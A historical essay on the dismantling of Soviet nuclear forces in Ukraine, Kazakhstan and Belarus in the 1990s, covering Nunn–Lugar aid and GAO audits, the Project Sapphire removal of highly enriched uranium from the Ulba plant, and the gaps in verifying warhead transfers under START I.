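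Both sides took a political risk. According to Russia Matters, a research website, the United States was helping institutions that had aimed nuclear weapons at it, while Russia was admitting a former enemy to its most sensitive sites. Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, warned Yeltsin in a March 1992 letter that the Americans wanted a full inventory of Russia's nuclear weapons in order to bring the weapons under American control. In the letter, which the National Security Archive has published, he suggested turning to European governments instead, though he acknowledged that some agreements with Washington could benefit both countries.

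The Pentagon's commitments grew from $31 million in the spring of 1993 to $177 million a year later, $434 million by the end of September 1994 and almost $599 million by May 1995, but by then the Pentagon had paid out less than $177 million. Congress authorised $1.2 billion for 1992 to 1994, but the authority to spend $330 million of it expired before the Pentagon could use it.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, thought the payment figures made the programme look slower than it was. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) checked 18 projects and found that contractors had done work worth $205.7 million by March 1995, almost double what the Pentagon had recorded as paid.

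Weak management was a more serious problem. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) reported that the Pentagon planned to commit 81 per cent of the programme's funds to 36 projects, mostly in its priority areas, but had never estimated what the whole job would require. The Pentagon produced its first multi-year plan only after Congress demanded one.

### Audits of the equipment

The agreements gave the United States the right to check that recipients were using the aid as intended, but Russia and later Ukraine objected to the procedures, which took months to settle. American auditors examined a satellite communications link in Belarus in January 1995. They completed their first equipment audit in Russia on 19 May 1995, when they inspected rail car upgrade kits, the last of which had arrived seven months earlier.

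Congress had also asked the Pentagon to account for all the aid by January 1995. The Pentagon's report came out almost five months late. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a follow-up from later that year, found that the Pentagon report's delivery lists were outdated and inaccurate and that it lacked the legally required description of the equipment's condition.

### Equipment for moving the warheads

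The United States sent Russia 4,000 armoured blankets between July 1992 and June 1993 to protect warheads in transit, and 115 kits for upgrading the rail cars that carried them. It also agreed to provide equipment for dealing with accidents. Britain promised 250 "super-containers" for weapons and 20 road vehicles, and France promised more containers. France, Germany and Italy offered emergency equipment and training.

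The blankets all arrived too late for the tactical weapons, the last of which left Ukraine in May 1992, but they were more useful for the strategic warheads. Russian officials told GAO that they had used the blankets to protect 600 warheads coming from Ukraine. The rail-car kits arrived later, and Russia was still installing most of them in March 1995 because it had run short of money. The Pentagon said that upgraded cars had carried warheads from both Ukraine and Kazakhstan, but they can't have carried many of the early shipments.

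Even with these improvements, GAO judged the railways unsafe by Western standards. Russian officials also worried about criminals and the railways' poor condition.

American equipment helped Russia transport warheads but not take them apart. Russia told the United States that it didn't need help with dismantlement, although it accepted French machine tools worth about $5 million. The United States also agreed to help build a storage site at Mayak for material from dismantled warheads.

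### Money for missiles, silos and bombers

Most of the machinery was for destroying the missiles, silos and bombers. Under an August 1993 agreement, Russia was to receive cranes, plasma cutters and bulldozers for its land-based missiles, shears for submarine launch tubes, and guillotines for cutting up bombers. The first deliveries to Ukraine were more basic: mobile cranes, all-terrain vehicles, fuel, tyres and batteries.

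The table shows the aid planned for destroying strategic weapons and how much of it had turned into equipment or work by the spring of 1995. The planned sum for Ukraine comes from De Andreis and Calogero, and the other figures come from GAO.

| Country | Planned | Delivered or carried out by spring 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $150 million | $56 million |
| Ukraine | $185 million | over $52 million |
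| Kazakhstan | $70 million | under $50,000 |
| Belarus | $11 million | nothing |

The $185 million comes to a little over $1 million for each of Ukraine's 176 missiles and its silo. Total promised aid was larger because it also covered export controls, communications links and the conversion of arms factories. In February 1994, immediately after Kazakhstan joined the NPT, Clinton doubled the $85 million promised to it. In March he doubled Ukraine's disarmament aid to $350 million.

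Kazakhstan had received almost nothing because the American work there could not start until Russia had removed the missiles from their silos. Russian security concerns delayed the project by several months, and the two countries also had to settle who controlled the silos and who was responsible for eliminating them.

### From missile to empty silo at Pervomaysk

The missile base at Pervomaysk, in southern Ukraine, had 40 SS-19 and 46 SS-24 missiles. They carried 700 warheads, more than half of the warheads on Ukraine's missiles. The base was part of the 43rd Rocket Army, which had 35,000 men in Ukraine and Belarus at the start of 1991. Its commander, Colonel General Vladimir Mikhtyuk, told Harahan that his crews often worked in enclosed spaces deep underground, in difficult living conditions.

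The first step was deactivation, and by November 1994 crews had taken the warheads off all 86 missiles. GAO said the American vehicles and cranes helped. Ukraine's need for tyres and batteries suggests how short of supplies its army was.

The warheads then went into storage until a train could take them to Russia. By that autumn, 360 of the 700 had left Ukraine in four trainloads of about 90 each, and roughly 340 were still in storage. The soldiers also had to move warheads between trucks and rail cars. RFE/RL's *The Destruction Of Ukraine's Nuclear Arsenal*, a collection of dated photographs, shows troops practising this near Kirovohrad in December 1995 during an exercise on transport accidents.

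The two types of missile needed different treatment. The SS-19 used highly toxic liquid fuel, and Ukraine had no plant that could drain and dispose of it safely. The United States set aside over $30 million to build and equip one. By December 1994, American contractors were at work at the Yuzhmash factory in Dnipropetrovsk, which Kuchma had once run. By July 1996, workers in the city were taking SS-19s apart.

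The SS-24's solid fuel could not be pumped out. START I required Ukraine to destroy the missiles' silos but not the missiles, and in 1995 GAO was uncertain what Ukraine would do with them. Some stayed in their silos without warheads for years. Photographs from September 1998 show a crew at Pervomaysk lifting an SS-24 booster out of its silo.

A demolition team blew up each silo once it was empty. Explosions at Pervomaysk began no later than January 1996 and continued until 30 October 2001, when a team destroyed the last of the 46 SS-24 silos. This was seven years after the warheads had been removed from the missiles and five weeks before the START I deadline.

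Ukrainian law entitled officers to housing when they left the army, but the government told GAO that it could not afford to build enough and warned that dismantlement might slow down as a result. The programme planned about 428 homes, very few for an army of 35,000, although not all of those men were officers or needed a new home. RFE/RL's *Inside The Program To Dismantle Ukraine's Nuclear Weapons* reports that the Americans helped turn a missile site at Pervomaysk into what official captions call a "factory and residential community".

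Lugar recalled a similar problem at a base in Belarus. The people there had very good housing and were prepared to keep the missiles to keep their homes, so the United States had to help build new housing elsewhere before the missiles could go.

### When each republic was free of warheads

| Republic | Late 1994 | 1995 | Last warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | All 40 bombers and 12 of 104 missiles gone | No warheads left by April | By April 1995 |
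| Ukraine | 360 warheads gone | About 700 warheads gone by April | On trains that departed on 31 May 1996 |
| Belarus | 45 of 81 missiles gone | 63 missiles gone by July | November 1996 |

Kazakhstan finished first. In March 1994 Nazarbaev and Yeltsin agreed that all the warheads would leave by the middle of 1995 and that the missiles and silos would be gone two years later. In December 1994, 920 of the 1,040 missile warheads were still there, but Russia removed them all by April 1995, at about 200 a month, three times Ukraine's average of roughly 65.

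The difference suggests that the railways did not determine how quickly warheads left Ukraine. Ukraine was releasing its warheads in step with fuel deliveries, while Kazakhstan had no such arrangement with Russia. Moving the warheads was also easier than disposing of the missiles. Russia had to stop dismantling Kazakhstan's SS-18s for three months because it could not transport and dispose of their liquid fuel quickly enough.

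The last two trains from Ukraine carried 40 warheads, and Kyiv announced in June that the country was free of nuclear weapons. Ukraine still had empty missiles and silos. It also had most of its bombers and their cruise missiles, some of which it handed to Russia in 1999.

Belarus had the fewest weapons and had made the fewest demands, yet it finished last. It missed its original deadline of mid-1994 and a later one at the end of 1995. Most of the second delay occurred because the new president, Lukashenka, halted the shipments in July 1995. Belarus had joined the NPT two years earlier, but its treaty commitments and its willingness to disarm in 1993 did not guarantee that a new president would keep to the schedule.

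### The weapons that Russia kept in service

Russia scrapped the missiles from Kazakhstan and was due to dismantle the warheads from Ukraine, but it added other weapons to its own forces. The SS-25s from Belarus were modern and mobile, so Russia could use them without building new silos. De Andreis and Calogero count the first 45 among Russia's forces in late 1994.

The same count includes the 40 Bear-H bombers from Kazakhstan, which made up nearly two-thirds of Russia's 63 aircraft of that type. Russia had stopped building strategic bombers, so it could not easily have replaced them.

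The 81 missiles from Belarus and the roughly 370 cruise missiles that came with the bombers carried about 450 of the roughly 3,200 strategic warheads that had been outside Russia. About one in seven of those warheads therefore moved to Russia and stayed in service. This was compatible with the American aim of having only one nuclear successor state, but it was not disarmament. Russia also benefited militarily from the consolidation, regardless of its view of American inspectors.

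### What the aid changed

To show how much the programme had achieved, the Pentagon pointed out in 1995 that the former Soviet states had deactivated missiles carrying 2,825 warheads since 1991 and eliminated about 630 launchers and bombers. GAO replied that Russia had destroyed more than 400 of the 630 by July 1994, two months before the first American dismantlement equipment reached the country. The Pentagon also claimed that Russia was using American guillotine shears to cut up bombers, but GAO found that the shears had not yet cut up any.

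GAO asked for evidence of how many weapons the aid had helped to eliminate. Pentagon officials answered that the number might be impossible to work out. The same difficulty affects later totals, such as the 7,600 deactivated warheads that Nunn and Lugar credit to the programme in their foreword to Harahan's history.

Russia removed all the warheads from Kazakhstan while Kazakhstan was receiving almost no dismantlement aid, and more than half of the missiles in Belarus left before that country received any. American blankets and rail cars may have made the journeys safer, but Russia would very probably have collected these weapons anyway. Russia also met its own START I limit on launchers by April 1995, mostly without American equipment, although its officials said the work was straining their resources.

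Ukraine needed the help more. Its officials told GAO that they could not continue without American aid. They had an incentive to tell a donor this, but GAO had independently concluded that Ukraine lacked the means to destroy its silos as the treaty required. Soviet troops had routinely moved warheads for maintenance, so they could probably have removed them without American cranes, though more slowly. Without American aid, Ukraine would most likely have ended up with no warheads but many intact silos and fuelled missiles.

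The political effect is harder to judge. The Pentagon and the State Department complained that GAO had ignored how promises of aid had persuaded governments to disarm. GAO did not dispute that this mattered, but said it had measured only what the equipment did. An American offer of $175 million failed to win Ukraine's ratification in 1992 and 1993. The Trilateral Statement, which offered at least that much plus reactor fuel and security assurances, succeeded. Aid was therefore part of a successful bargain, but there is little sign that it would have been enough by itself.

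Vitaly Kataev, a Russian veteran of the missile industry, argued in September 1994 that Russia should stop asking Ukraine for the warheads. In a paper published by the National Security Archive, he wrote that Soviet warheads had a permitted life of 12 years and that those in Ukraine were at least five to eight years old. He predicted that Ukraine would soon beg Russia to take them and would have to pay for the transfer. Waiting might have saved Russia money, but it would have left ageing warheads in Ukraine and START I on hold.

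Critics in Washington complained that the programme was too small and slow, and that Congress could not tell what it was paying for. GAO was particularly sceptical of spending on anything other than the weapons themselves. It found that most of the projects to convert arms factories were reviving plants that had already stopped production, and that weapons scientists on American grants could still work on weapons the rest of the time. In Senate testimony in 2000, GAO questioned whether Russia would ever pay its agreed share of the costs or be able to maintain what the United States had provided.

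William Perry, a former defence secretary, said that the Nunn–Lugar programme had produced more American security per dollar than any weapons system ever built. His comparison can't be tested, and he had run the department responsible for the programme. Still, the sums were small by military standards, and the United States was paying to remove warheads that had been aimed at it.

Some Ukrainians objected to the disarmament itself. Several members of parliament organised a protest in Kyiv in January 1996, when most of the strategic warheads had probably already gone. Others regretted losing the aircraft, which could also have carried conventional weapons. The programme destroyed 27 Tu-95 and 11 Tu-160 bombers in Ukraine. Budjeryn told RFE/RL that an American official had seen military pilots crying as workers cut up new Tu-160s. She said many Ukrainians now see giving up the bombers and cruise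 missiles as "a triumph of hope over prudence".

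## The removal of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan in Project Sapphire

Russia removed the last warheads from Kazakhstan by April 1995. It left behind about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which the Soviet Union had set aside for submarine reactors and never put into a weapon. The United States bought it and flew it to Tennessee in November 1994, in a secret operation code-named Project Sapphire. According to the National Security Archive (2014), this was the first major American operation under the Nunn–Lugar programme to secure vulnerable nuclear material in the former Soviet Union.

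### The uranium at the Ulba plant

The uranium was in a warehouse at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, an industrial city in eastern Kazakhstan. The plant had supplied almost half the fuel pellets for Soviet-type power reactors. Kassenova (2022), in *Project Sapphire*, traces the uranium to the Alfa submarine project, for which the plant had also made fuel. After the Soviet collapse, Russian orders stopped and the workers went unpaid for months, while the uranium remained in the warehouse.

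*Project Sapphire* (Tirpak, 1995) reports that Kazakh officials discovered the uranium in 1992 while surveying what Moscow had left on their territory. They protected it with locks, gates and militiamen with dogs. Jeffrey Starr, the Pentagon official who later ran the operation, doubted that these could stop terrorists or even a well-armed gang. According to The Moscow Times' *How U.S. Tackled Uranium Transfer*, the plant also had no radiation sensors on the material and noted its presence by hand in record books.

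By 1993 Kazakhstan was preparing to join the NPT and admit IAEA inspectors. It had no use for the uranium, so its leaders informally offered it to the United States. That September Vitalii Mette, the plant's director and a former submarine officer, met Andy Weber, an American diplomat, in the office of a hunting-equipment company. Later that day he told Weber and the ambassador, William Courtney, that the plant had uranium, but did not say how much or how enriched it was.

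In December, a man Weber knew as Colonel Korbator took him for a walk through a courtyard and handed him a piece of paper with the details. neweurasia's *Half a Ton of Uranium -- and a Long Flight* gives its text as "U235; 90 percent; 600 kilos".

Janet Bogue, who joined the embassy in 1994, gives a different account in an oral history published in *Operation Sapphire* (Allegar, 2020). She says the Kazakh science minister told one of her colleagues about the uranium after a day's skiing. Kassenova's version is probably more reliable, because Bogue was not yet in Kazakhstan in 1993 and puts the amount at 500 kilograms. In both versions, the United States learned of the uranium because a Kazakh official chose to mention it.

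### Checking the claim

The State Department immediately asked the embassy for more information, then did nothing for a month. Kassenova suggests that officials were busy with Ukraine and North Korea and had no precedent for such a removal. Bogue recalls that they were simply reluctant. Officials in Washington expected the removal to be expensive and at first did not believe that the uranium was highly enriched. Embassy staff showed them a map of Kazakhstan and its neighbours and warned them how a refusal would look in The Washington Post if the uranium ended up in the wrong hands.

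Nazarbayev allowed an expert to visit the plant after Courtney and Weber asked him in Washington in February 1994. In early March, Weber and Elwood Gift, an engineer from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, collected eight samples. Ulba's laboratory analysed four of them the same day, and the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, which stored American HEU, then tested all eight.

*Analysis of HEU Samples from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant* (Gift and Riedy, 1995) reports an average enrichment of 89.62 per cent. Ulba's own measurements agreed to within about 0.06 of a percentage point. The samples also contained traces of plutonium and uranium-236, a sign that Soviet plants had made the HEU partly from uranium recovered from reactors.

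The samples contained less than 15 grams of uranium in total. They confirmed that Ulba had described the material honestly, but someone had to go through the containers to find out how much of it there was.

### Guarding it, sending it to Russia or flying it out

Starr said there was information suggesting that Iran knew about the plant, and there were unconfirmed reports that Iranian agents had tried to contact Kazakh officials about buying the uranium. In March 1992 General Zelentsov had already denied reports that tactical warheads from Kazakhstan had gone to Iran, according to *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*.

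William Potter, an American scholar of nuclear proliferation, wrote in Transitions that the team repacking the uranium found empty canisters with Tehran addresses. This is suggestive, but it does not show that anyone had sold uranium. Ulba also made beryllium, a metal used in civilian products and weapons, and the canisters may have been meant for that.

Theft by an employee was another danger. In July 1994 the American embassy in Moscow reported that workers at two Russian weapons laboratories had gone three months without pay, and warned that this made thefts more likely. Ulba's workers had been in a similar position.

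Starr's team first considered leaving the uranium at Ulba under better guard. This would have avoided a risky journey, but Kazakhstan could not afford to maintain the security. The United States would have had to pay for it indefinitely without being sure how good it was.

Some American officials wanted Russia to take the uranium instead. That would have matched their policy on warheads and spared Washington most of the legal and financial trouble. But Russia did not want it. "We produce enough of it ourselves," an official of its atomic energy ministry said afterwards, according to Time's *Arms Control*. The ministry had disclosed in 1993 that Russia had up to 1,200 tonnes of HEU, about 2,000 times the amount at Ulba.

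When the Americans first approached the ministry, a junior official asked for a share of Kazakhstan's proceeds. Vice President Al Gore then wrote to the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, and Nazarbayev telephoned Yeltsin, who promised not to interfere. According to Time, Moscow gave its approval in June 1994.

Gore carefully avoided asking for permission in his letter, and a Pentagon official told Tirpak that Russia "would have no veto power". But Russia could have caused serious difficulty, because Starr expected the aircraft to cross Russian airspace. He considered Russian cooperation essential, even if it was only tacit. American officials also feared that if they told Moscow, a corrupt Russian might sell the information to the people they were trying to keep away from the uranium.

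### Four weeks of repacking

A small American team surveyed the plant from 3 to 6 August. The planners wanted the uranium out by 1 November, before winter, but Clinton did not sign the order until 7 October. Over the next two days, three C-5s, the largest American transport aircraft, left for Kazakhstan with the team and its equipment.

DTRA's *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, a formerly secret Pentagon document, lists a team of 31. Twenty-five were technicians from Martin Marietta Energy Systems, an Energy Department contractor, and four came from the On-Site Inspection Agency, which normally monitored the destruction of missiles. The other two were a communications technician and a doctor. Tirpak counts 32, but the Pentagon's list is more detailed.

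They set up a laboratory in a large, unheated room where the plant had stored coins minted on the site. From 14 October to 11 November they worked 12 hours a day, six days a week. A bus brought them before dawn and took them back after dark so that fewer people would see them.

The uranium was in 1,032 containers of various shapes and sizes. Some of it was metal or oxide, and some was in fuel rods, graphite blocks and production waste. Most of it was alloyed with beryllium, which is poisonous to breathe in, and much of it was damp and corrosive. The technicians had to take it out of its old containers and bake it in ovens to drive off water and oil. They sealed it in small cans and packed the cans into steel drums.

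The team processed about 40 of the old containers on an average working day and filled 448 drums. Some press reports mention 1,400 containers, but these must have been the small cans, which were packed about three to a drum. Each drum held only about 1.3 kilograms of HEU on average, presumably because too much in one place could start a chain reaction.

The Pentagon report praises the technicians' skill but criticizes their discipline. The technicians discussed classified details in the hotel within earshot of foreigners, and some called home on the local telephone system. The embassy in Almaty had no secure line to the team. One Ulba employee repeatedly gave the Americans false information and took two of them, both wearing respirators, into a building where beryllium and uranium were burning. The report gives the military's view of a mostly civilian team, so its harsh judgement of the civilian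 leader may be incomplete.

### How much uranium there was

Many later accounts repeat the figure of 600 kilograms, which came from Korbator's note. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Finding of No Significant Impact* (1995), a censored version of an assessment from October 1994, gives an expected amount of about 566 kilograms of HEU in 2,200 kilograms of material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581 kilograms, the most precise figure for the amount that left the country.

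The Pentagon report describes the 600 kilograms as pure uranium-235, but this must be a mistake or loose wording. At the enrichment Gift and Riedy measured, 581 kilograms of HEU contained about 520 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about 20 bombs by the IAEA's threshold of 25 kilograms each.

Potter reports that the Americans removed more HEU than the plant had declared. If the Energy Department's 566 kilograms came from that declaration, the excess was 15 kilograms. This is less than 3 per cent of the total, a small error for a plant that kept its accounts on paper, but about half the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

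### The convoy and the flights

The drums were ready by mid-November, but the aircraft were late. The Pentagon had ordered five C-5s, but only three had reached the base in Turkey, and the duty officers could not explain where the others were. Snow, mechanical faults and outdated weather forecasts then kept the three on the ground or forced them back until 19 November.

The planners had wanted a single convoy, so that any thieves would have only one chance and no warning. When only one aircraft got through, they split the uranium into two loads. The first trucks left Ulba before dawn with police and Kazakh special forces for the 18-mile drive to the airport. The authorities had closed the roads and turned on every available light.

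Rain was freezing on the road, and the trucks began to slide. Weber later said he could not imagine having to report to Washington that a truck had gone into the Irtysh River. Bogue recalls that one car in the convoy left the road, but it was not carrying uranium. At the airport, workers blew ice off the runway with a jet engine mounted on a truck.

The first aircraft took off on 20 November with half the uranium, and the rest followed the next day. The aircraft flew for about 20 hours to Dover Air Force Base in Delaware, refuelling in the air to avoid landing in another country. The original plan was for two refuellings, but there were three according to the Pentagon report and five according to Tirpak. Guarded trucks then took the drums to Oak Ridge.

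### Why the operation stayed secret

The uranium was easiest to steal after the Americans had repacked it in drums for safe transport. Before that, it was scattered among more than a thousand containers, and much of it was corrosive or awkward to handle. Anyone could move the new drums without special equipment, so an early announcement would have let thieves know where the uranium was and when they could most easily take it.

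Starr also feared that if thieves or hostile governments learned of the plan, they would try to reach the uranium before the team did, according to the Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*. He thought that too many people already knew by the end of the summer.

The governments therefore negotiated through the embassy in Almaty and sent no delegations. The Energy Department classified its environmental assessment, which it would normally have had to publish. The defence, state and energy secretaries announced the operation on 23 November, after the uranium had reached the United States.

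Secrecy made the operation harder. For the first week, some of the duty officers on the team's secure line to the Pentagon had never heard of the project and were little help. The Pentagon also had trouble getting permission for aircraft with a hazardous cargo to cross other countries. No one could hide three C-5s landing at a provincial airport, so the secrecy probably protected the convoy's date and route better than it concealed the American presence.

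### What Kazakhstan received

The State Department paid the plant for the uranium, and the Defense and Energy departments paid for their own work. According to Kassenova, the United States also gave aid in kind. It supplied medical facilities at Ulba and in the Semipalatinsk region, where Soviet nuclear tests had harmed people's health. The plant received equipment for guarding and accounting for its remaining material, and Kazakhstan's National Nuclear Center received patrol vehicles and computers.

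A Pentagon source told Time that the cash and other assistance came to about $100 million. The magazine put the cost of the operation itself at $7 million. Without a public breakdown, it is hard to tell how much of the $100 million paid for the uranium and how much was aid.

At the uranium purchase agreement with Russia's price of $24,000 per kilogram, 581 kilograms of HEU would have been worth roughly $14 million. If Time's total is right, the uranium's fuel value made up about one-seventh of the package. However, that total comes from a single unnamed official and could include aid that the United States would have given anyway.

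It would have made sense for the United States to pay well over the uranium's value as fuel. It wanted to keep the uranium from other buyers, and the uranium was worth far more to a government trying to build a bomb than to a power company. Kazakhstan had also offered the uranium before agreeing on a price, so a generous payment might encourage other governments to do the same.

### Storage and dilution

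The two governments agreed that Y-12 would store the uranium under IAEA inspection. The U.S. Department of Energy (1995) then planned to recover part of the cost by diluting the uranium and selling it as reactor fuel. It would mix the uranium with about 30 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, which contained roughly 20 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, so each kilogram from Ulba would yield about 35 kilograms of uranium for fuel. The Ulba uranium later went to a commercial plant near Lynchburg, Virginia.

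The Energy Department wanted to begin diluting the uranium within six to nine months of its arrival, mainly to show other governments, especially the former Soviet republics, that the United States would not use it in its own weapons. Dilution made this promise credible because the fuel would have to be enriched again to become weapon-grade. Russia made no comparable change to the warheads from Belarus and Kazakhstan that it kept in service.

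### Why the warheads could not go the same way

Kassenova stresses that Kazakhstan fully controlled its nuclear material, while Moscow commanded the warheads. Kazakhstan could therefore sell the uranium without first settling who commanded the guards. It also did not need to hand the uranium over in stages, as Ukraine did with its warheads, because the whole stock left within two days and the United States bought it outright.

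The material was also easier to check than warheads. Russia could not let outsiders open a warhead to weigh the uranium inside, because the design is secret. Ulba's metal and powder revealed no weapon design, so the Americans could test samples before they agreed to anything and then repack the whole stock themselves.

Removal to a third country was therefore an alternative to consolidation in Russia, but only for material like this uranium. To send the warheads to Tennessee, Moscow would have had to give its former enemy weapons that its own troops guarded, and reveal how they worked. Russia wanted the warheads but was indifferent to the uranium. If it had claimed the uranium as Soviet property, the United States would have faced the same ownership dispute that delayed the talks with Ukraine.

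Kazakhstan has since become a place to send uranium. In August 2017, the IAEA opened a reserve of low-enriched uranium at Ulba, which the agency owns and manages and Kazakhstan is responsible for securing. More than 30 years after Sapphire, Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the plant as part of a possible US-Iran peace deal, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*.

### The plutonium that remained

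After Sapphire, Kazakh officials told the Americans about other dangerous material, including used fuel containing tons of plutonium at a reactor in Aktau, on the Caspian Sea. Unlike the uranium at Ulba, which had never been in a reactor, used fuel is so radioactive that it needs heavy shielding. This makes it harder to steal, but also much harder to move.

Sandia Lab News (2011) describes how workers sealed the fuel rods in canisters and loaded these into 60 concrete and steel casks, each weighing 100 tons. The casks travelled for four days by train to Kurchatov, in north-east Kazakhstan, and then by truck to long-term storage. Three Americans rode on a rehearsal of the train journey in December 2009, fifteen years after the uranium had left Ulba. Kazakhstan moved the fuel to a safer site without giving it to another state.

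Kazakhstan also had plutonium at the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site, which Nazarbayev had closed in August 1991. Russia abandoned the site after the Soviet collapse, and scavengers began searching it for copper wiring and rails to sell. An official from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reported that an estimated 440 pounds (about 200 kilograms) of plutonium was still there. Knight Science Journalism, summarising a Washington Post investigation, says this was enough for a dozen or more weapons and that securing it took 17 years and $150 million.

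American crews also worked in the site's tunnels to prevent new nuclear tests there. Bogue says Kazakhstan's government asked the United States to destroy the tunnels because foreigners had asked about renting them for such tests. People could therefore know that a tunnel was dangerous as a test site before anyone had dealt with the plutonium left from earlier tests.

### What the inventories left out

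In the early 1990s, governments negotiated over counts of missiles, bombers and warheads, but these counts left out uranium in a factory warehouse and plutonium at a test site. Kazakhstan could truthfully say in April 1995 that it had no nuclear weapons left, though it still had enough plutonium to make many.

Even the officials who should have known about the uranium may not have. In January 1992 two Russian officials assured the American embassy in Moscow that the Central Asian republics could not produce weapon-grade material. They were right about production, but Kazakhstan already had more than half a tonne of such material. Kassenova thinks the Russian atomic energy ministry may have forgotten about the uranium at Ulba, because the people who knew had moved on and the Soviet Union had kept no precise totals of the nuclear material at its facilities.

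The 12th Main Directorate was responsible for the warheads, but the uranium at Ulba belonged to a cancelled project, and the plutonium at Semipalatinsk was left over from tests. Both materials were easy to overlook because nobody expected to use them again.

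## What was verified and what was taken on trust

The uranium at Ulba escaped notice because it was on nobody's list. The Russian military did have a list of the warheads, but no one else could see it. To confirm that a state has disarmed, inspectors need to know how many weapons it had, follow each one to the plant that takes it apart, and make sure the nuclear material does not go into new weapons. Outsiders could do something close to this for Soviet missiles, silos and bombers. For the warheads, they could check only a few steps and relied on Russia's word for the rest.

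### Following a warhead to the dismantlement plant

Verification was difficult from the start because the Soviet declarations for START I left out tactical weapons. Estimates of how many left Ukraine range from about 2,000 to 4,200. At 50 warheads per train, several trainloads could have gone missing without anyone outside Russia noticing.

Ukraine could watch strategic warheads leave more easily than tactical ones because its own troops manned the missile bases from 1993 and the number of warheads on each missile was known (six on an SS-19, ten on an SS-24). Russia still wanted to handle the warheads itself. *Diplomatic marathon* (Dubinin, 2005) describes a draft agreement that Dubinin's delegation presented at Irpin in January 1993. Under it, Russian specialists would do all the work on the warheads, while Ukraine would guard the outside of the storage sites and keep them running. The Ukrainians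 said they needed time to think about it.

Once a train had left, the 12th Main Directorate knew what was on it, but other governments had to guess. Satellites can detect movement but cannot distinguish nuclear from conventional weapons, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). The Russian military announced the warheads' arrival at the depots, and no international inspectors were there to count them. American auditors had the right to examine the rail cars their government had helped upgrade, but not the warheads inside.

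Outsiders also had to trust that Russia was looking after the weapons. In July 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, the atomic energy minister, wrote to Yeltsin that staff at Arzamas-16, one of the four sites that could dismantle warheads, had not received that month's pay. The National Security Archive published his letter, along with an American embassy cable from November 1994 about "holes in the fence" at Russian nuclear facilities. The Soviet system had depended on the secret police and on isolating nuclear specialists, and had few of the protections American sites had.

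| Step | Who outside Russia could check | By what means | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of strategic weapons | START I parties | Declarations, then inspections from 1995 | Spare warheads and real bomber loads |
| Inventory of tactical weapons | Nobody | None | The total, by several thousand |
| Removal from the site | Ukraine, in part | Its troops at the missile bases from 1993 | How many tactical weapons left |
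| Transit | Nobody | Satellites could see trains but not their cargo | Whether every warhead stayed on board |
| Arrival | Nobody | Russian announcements | Whether arrivals matched departures |
| Storage | Nobody | Russian statements | Numbers, condition and security at each depot |
| Dismantlement | Ukrainian observers, on paper | Agreements of 1992 and 1994 | How many warheads Russia took apart, and which ones |
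| Fate of the HEU | United States, for the uranium it bought | Monitors and instruments at Russian plants | Which warheads the uranium came from |
| Fate of the plutonium | Nobody, for most of it | Talks that produced no working inspections | How much came from warheads, and in what form |
| Missiles, silos and bombers | START I parties | Inspections and satellites | Very little |

### What START I inspected

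START I's verification was thorough for what the treaty covered. Each side declared the number, type and location of the weapons the treaty limited. The other side checked these declarations with satellites, radar that tracked missile tests, and inspectors, who mostly made simple measurements (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

The rules for silos were especially strict, requiring the owner to blow up a silo to a depth of six metres or dig it out to a depth of eight. Filatov (2019) recounts in *The Lost Nuclear Missile Shield of Ukraine* that Ukraine hoped to put some of its silos to civilian use and asked the treaty's commission in Geneva to relax the procedure. The commission had not agreed by January 1996. On 5 January, the defence ministers of Ukraine, Russia and the United States turned three keys together at Pervomaysk to blow up an SS-19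 silo.

The day before, in Kyiv, the Russian minister had said that 26 per cent of Ukraine's warheads still had to leave. START I did not require anyone to destroy the 74 per cent that had already gone. An inspector could look at the front of a missile to confirm that it carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. But the treaty stopped applying to warheads once soldiers took them off the missile, and their owner could then store them, take them apart or keep them as spares.

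One reason for this was that silos and bombers are harder to hide than warheads, which fit in a truck. Another was that a strategic warhead is little threat to another continent without a missile or bomber to carry it there. Both governments also wanted to remain free to keep warheads in reserve. According to De Andreis and Calogero, the United States was considering an inactive reserve of 4,000 to 5,000 warheads, so it had reason not to press for a rule that Russia would have wanted to apply to both sides.

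When the US Senate approved START I in October 1992, it accepted a condition from Senator Joseph Biden that any further strategic arms treaty should include monitoring of warhead stockpiles and the plants that made them. The Bush administration did not accept that this obliged it to negotiate inspections, because of security interests and an American law that protects weapon designs. START II, which Bush signed three months later, did not cover stockpiles either.

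START I also came too late for much of the transfer. It entered into force in December 1994, more than two years after the last tactical weapons had left Ukraine. By then, some 900 of the roughly 3,200 strategic warheads outside Russia had also left: 360 from Ukraine, 490 from Kazakhstan and 45 from Belarus.

### Why nobody inspected the tactical weapons

The presidential initiatives of 1991 covered the tactical weapons but included no inspections. Li Qinggong, a Chinese commentator whose article JPRS translated, thought this was new. Earlier disarmament proposals had often stalled over negotiating programmes and inspection, but this time neither side had demanded them.

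The Bush administration held that "unilateral" reductions did not need verification. Paine and Cochran argue in *Kiev Conference* that this position was the main obstacle to inspecting the withdrawal from Ukraine. Both men worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council and had long campaigned for controls on warheads. In December 1991 they went to Moscow and Kyiv with other American specialists to discuss how inspectors could verify the destruction of warheads.

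Paine and Cochran found that the Ukrainian government wanted international inspectors. Several Russian officials, including General Geliy Batenin, an adviser to Yeltsin, supported the idea. But Russia would not admit inspectors unless the United States did the same. Reformers in the Russian foreign policy establishment said they had no personal objection to going first, but feared that nationalists would accuse them of selling out their country's security. The US government did not want Russians in American weapon depots. Paine and Cochran say this was because it worried about design secrets and wanted to keep the option of building more weapons.

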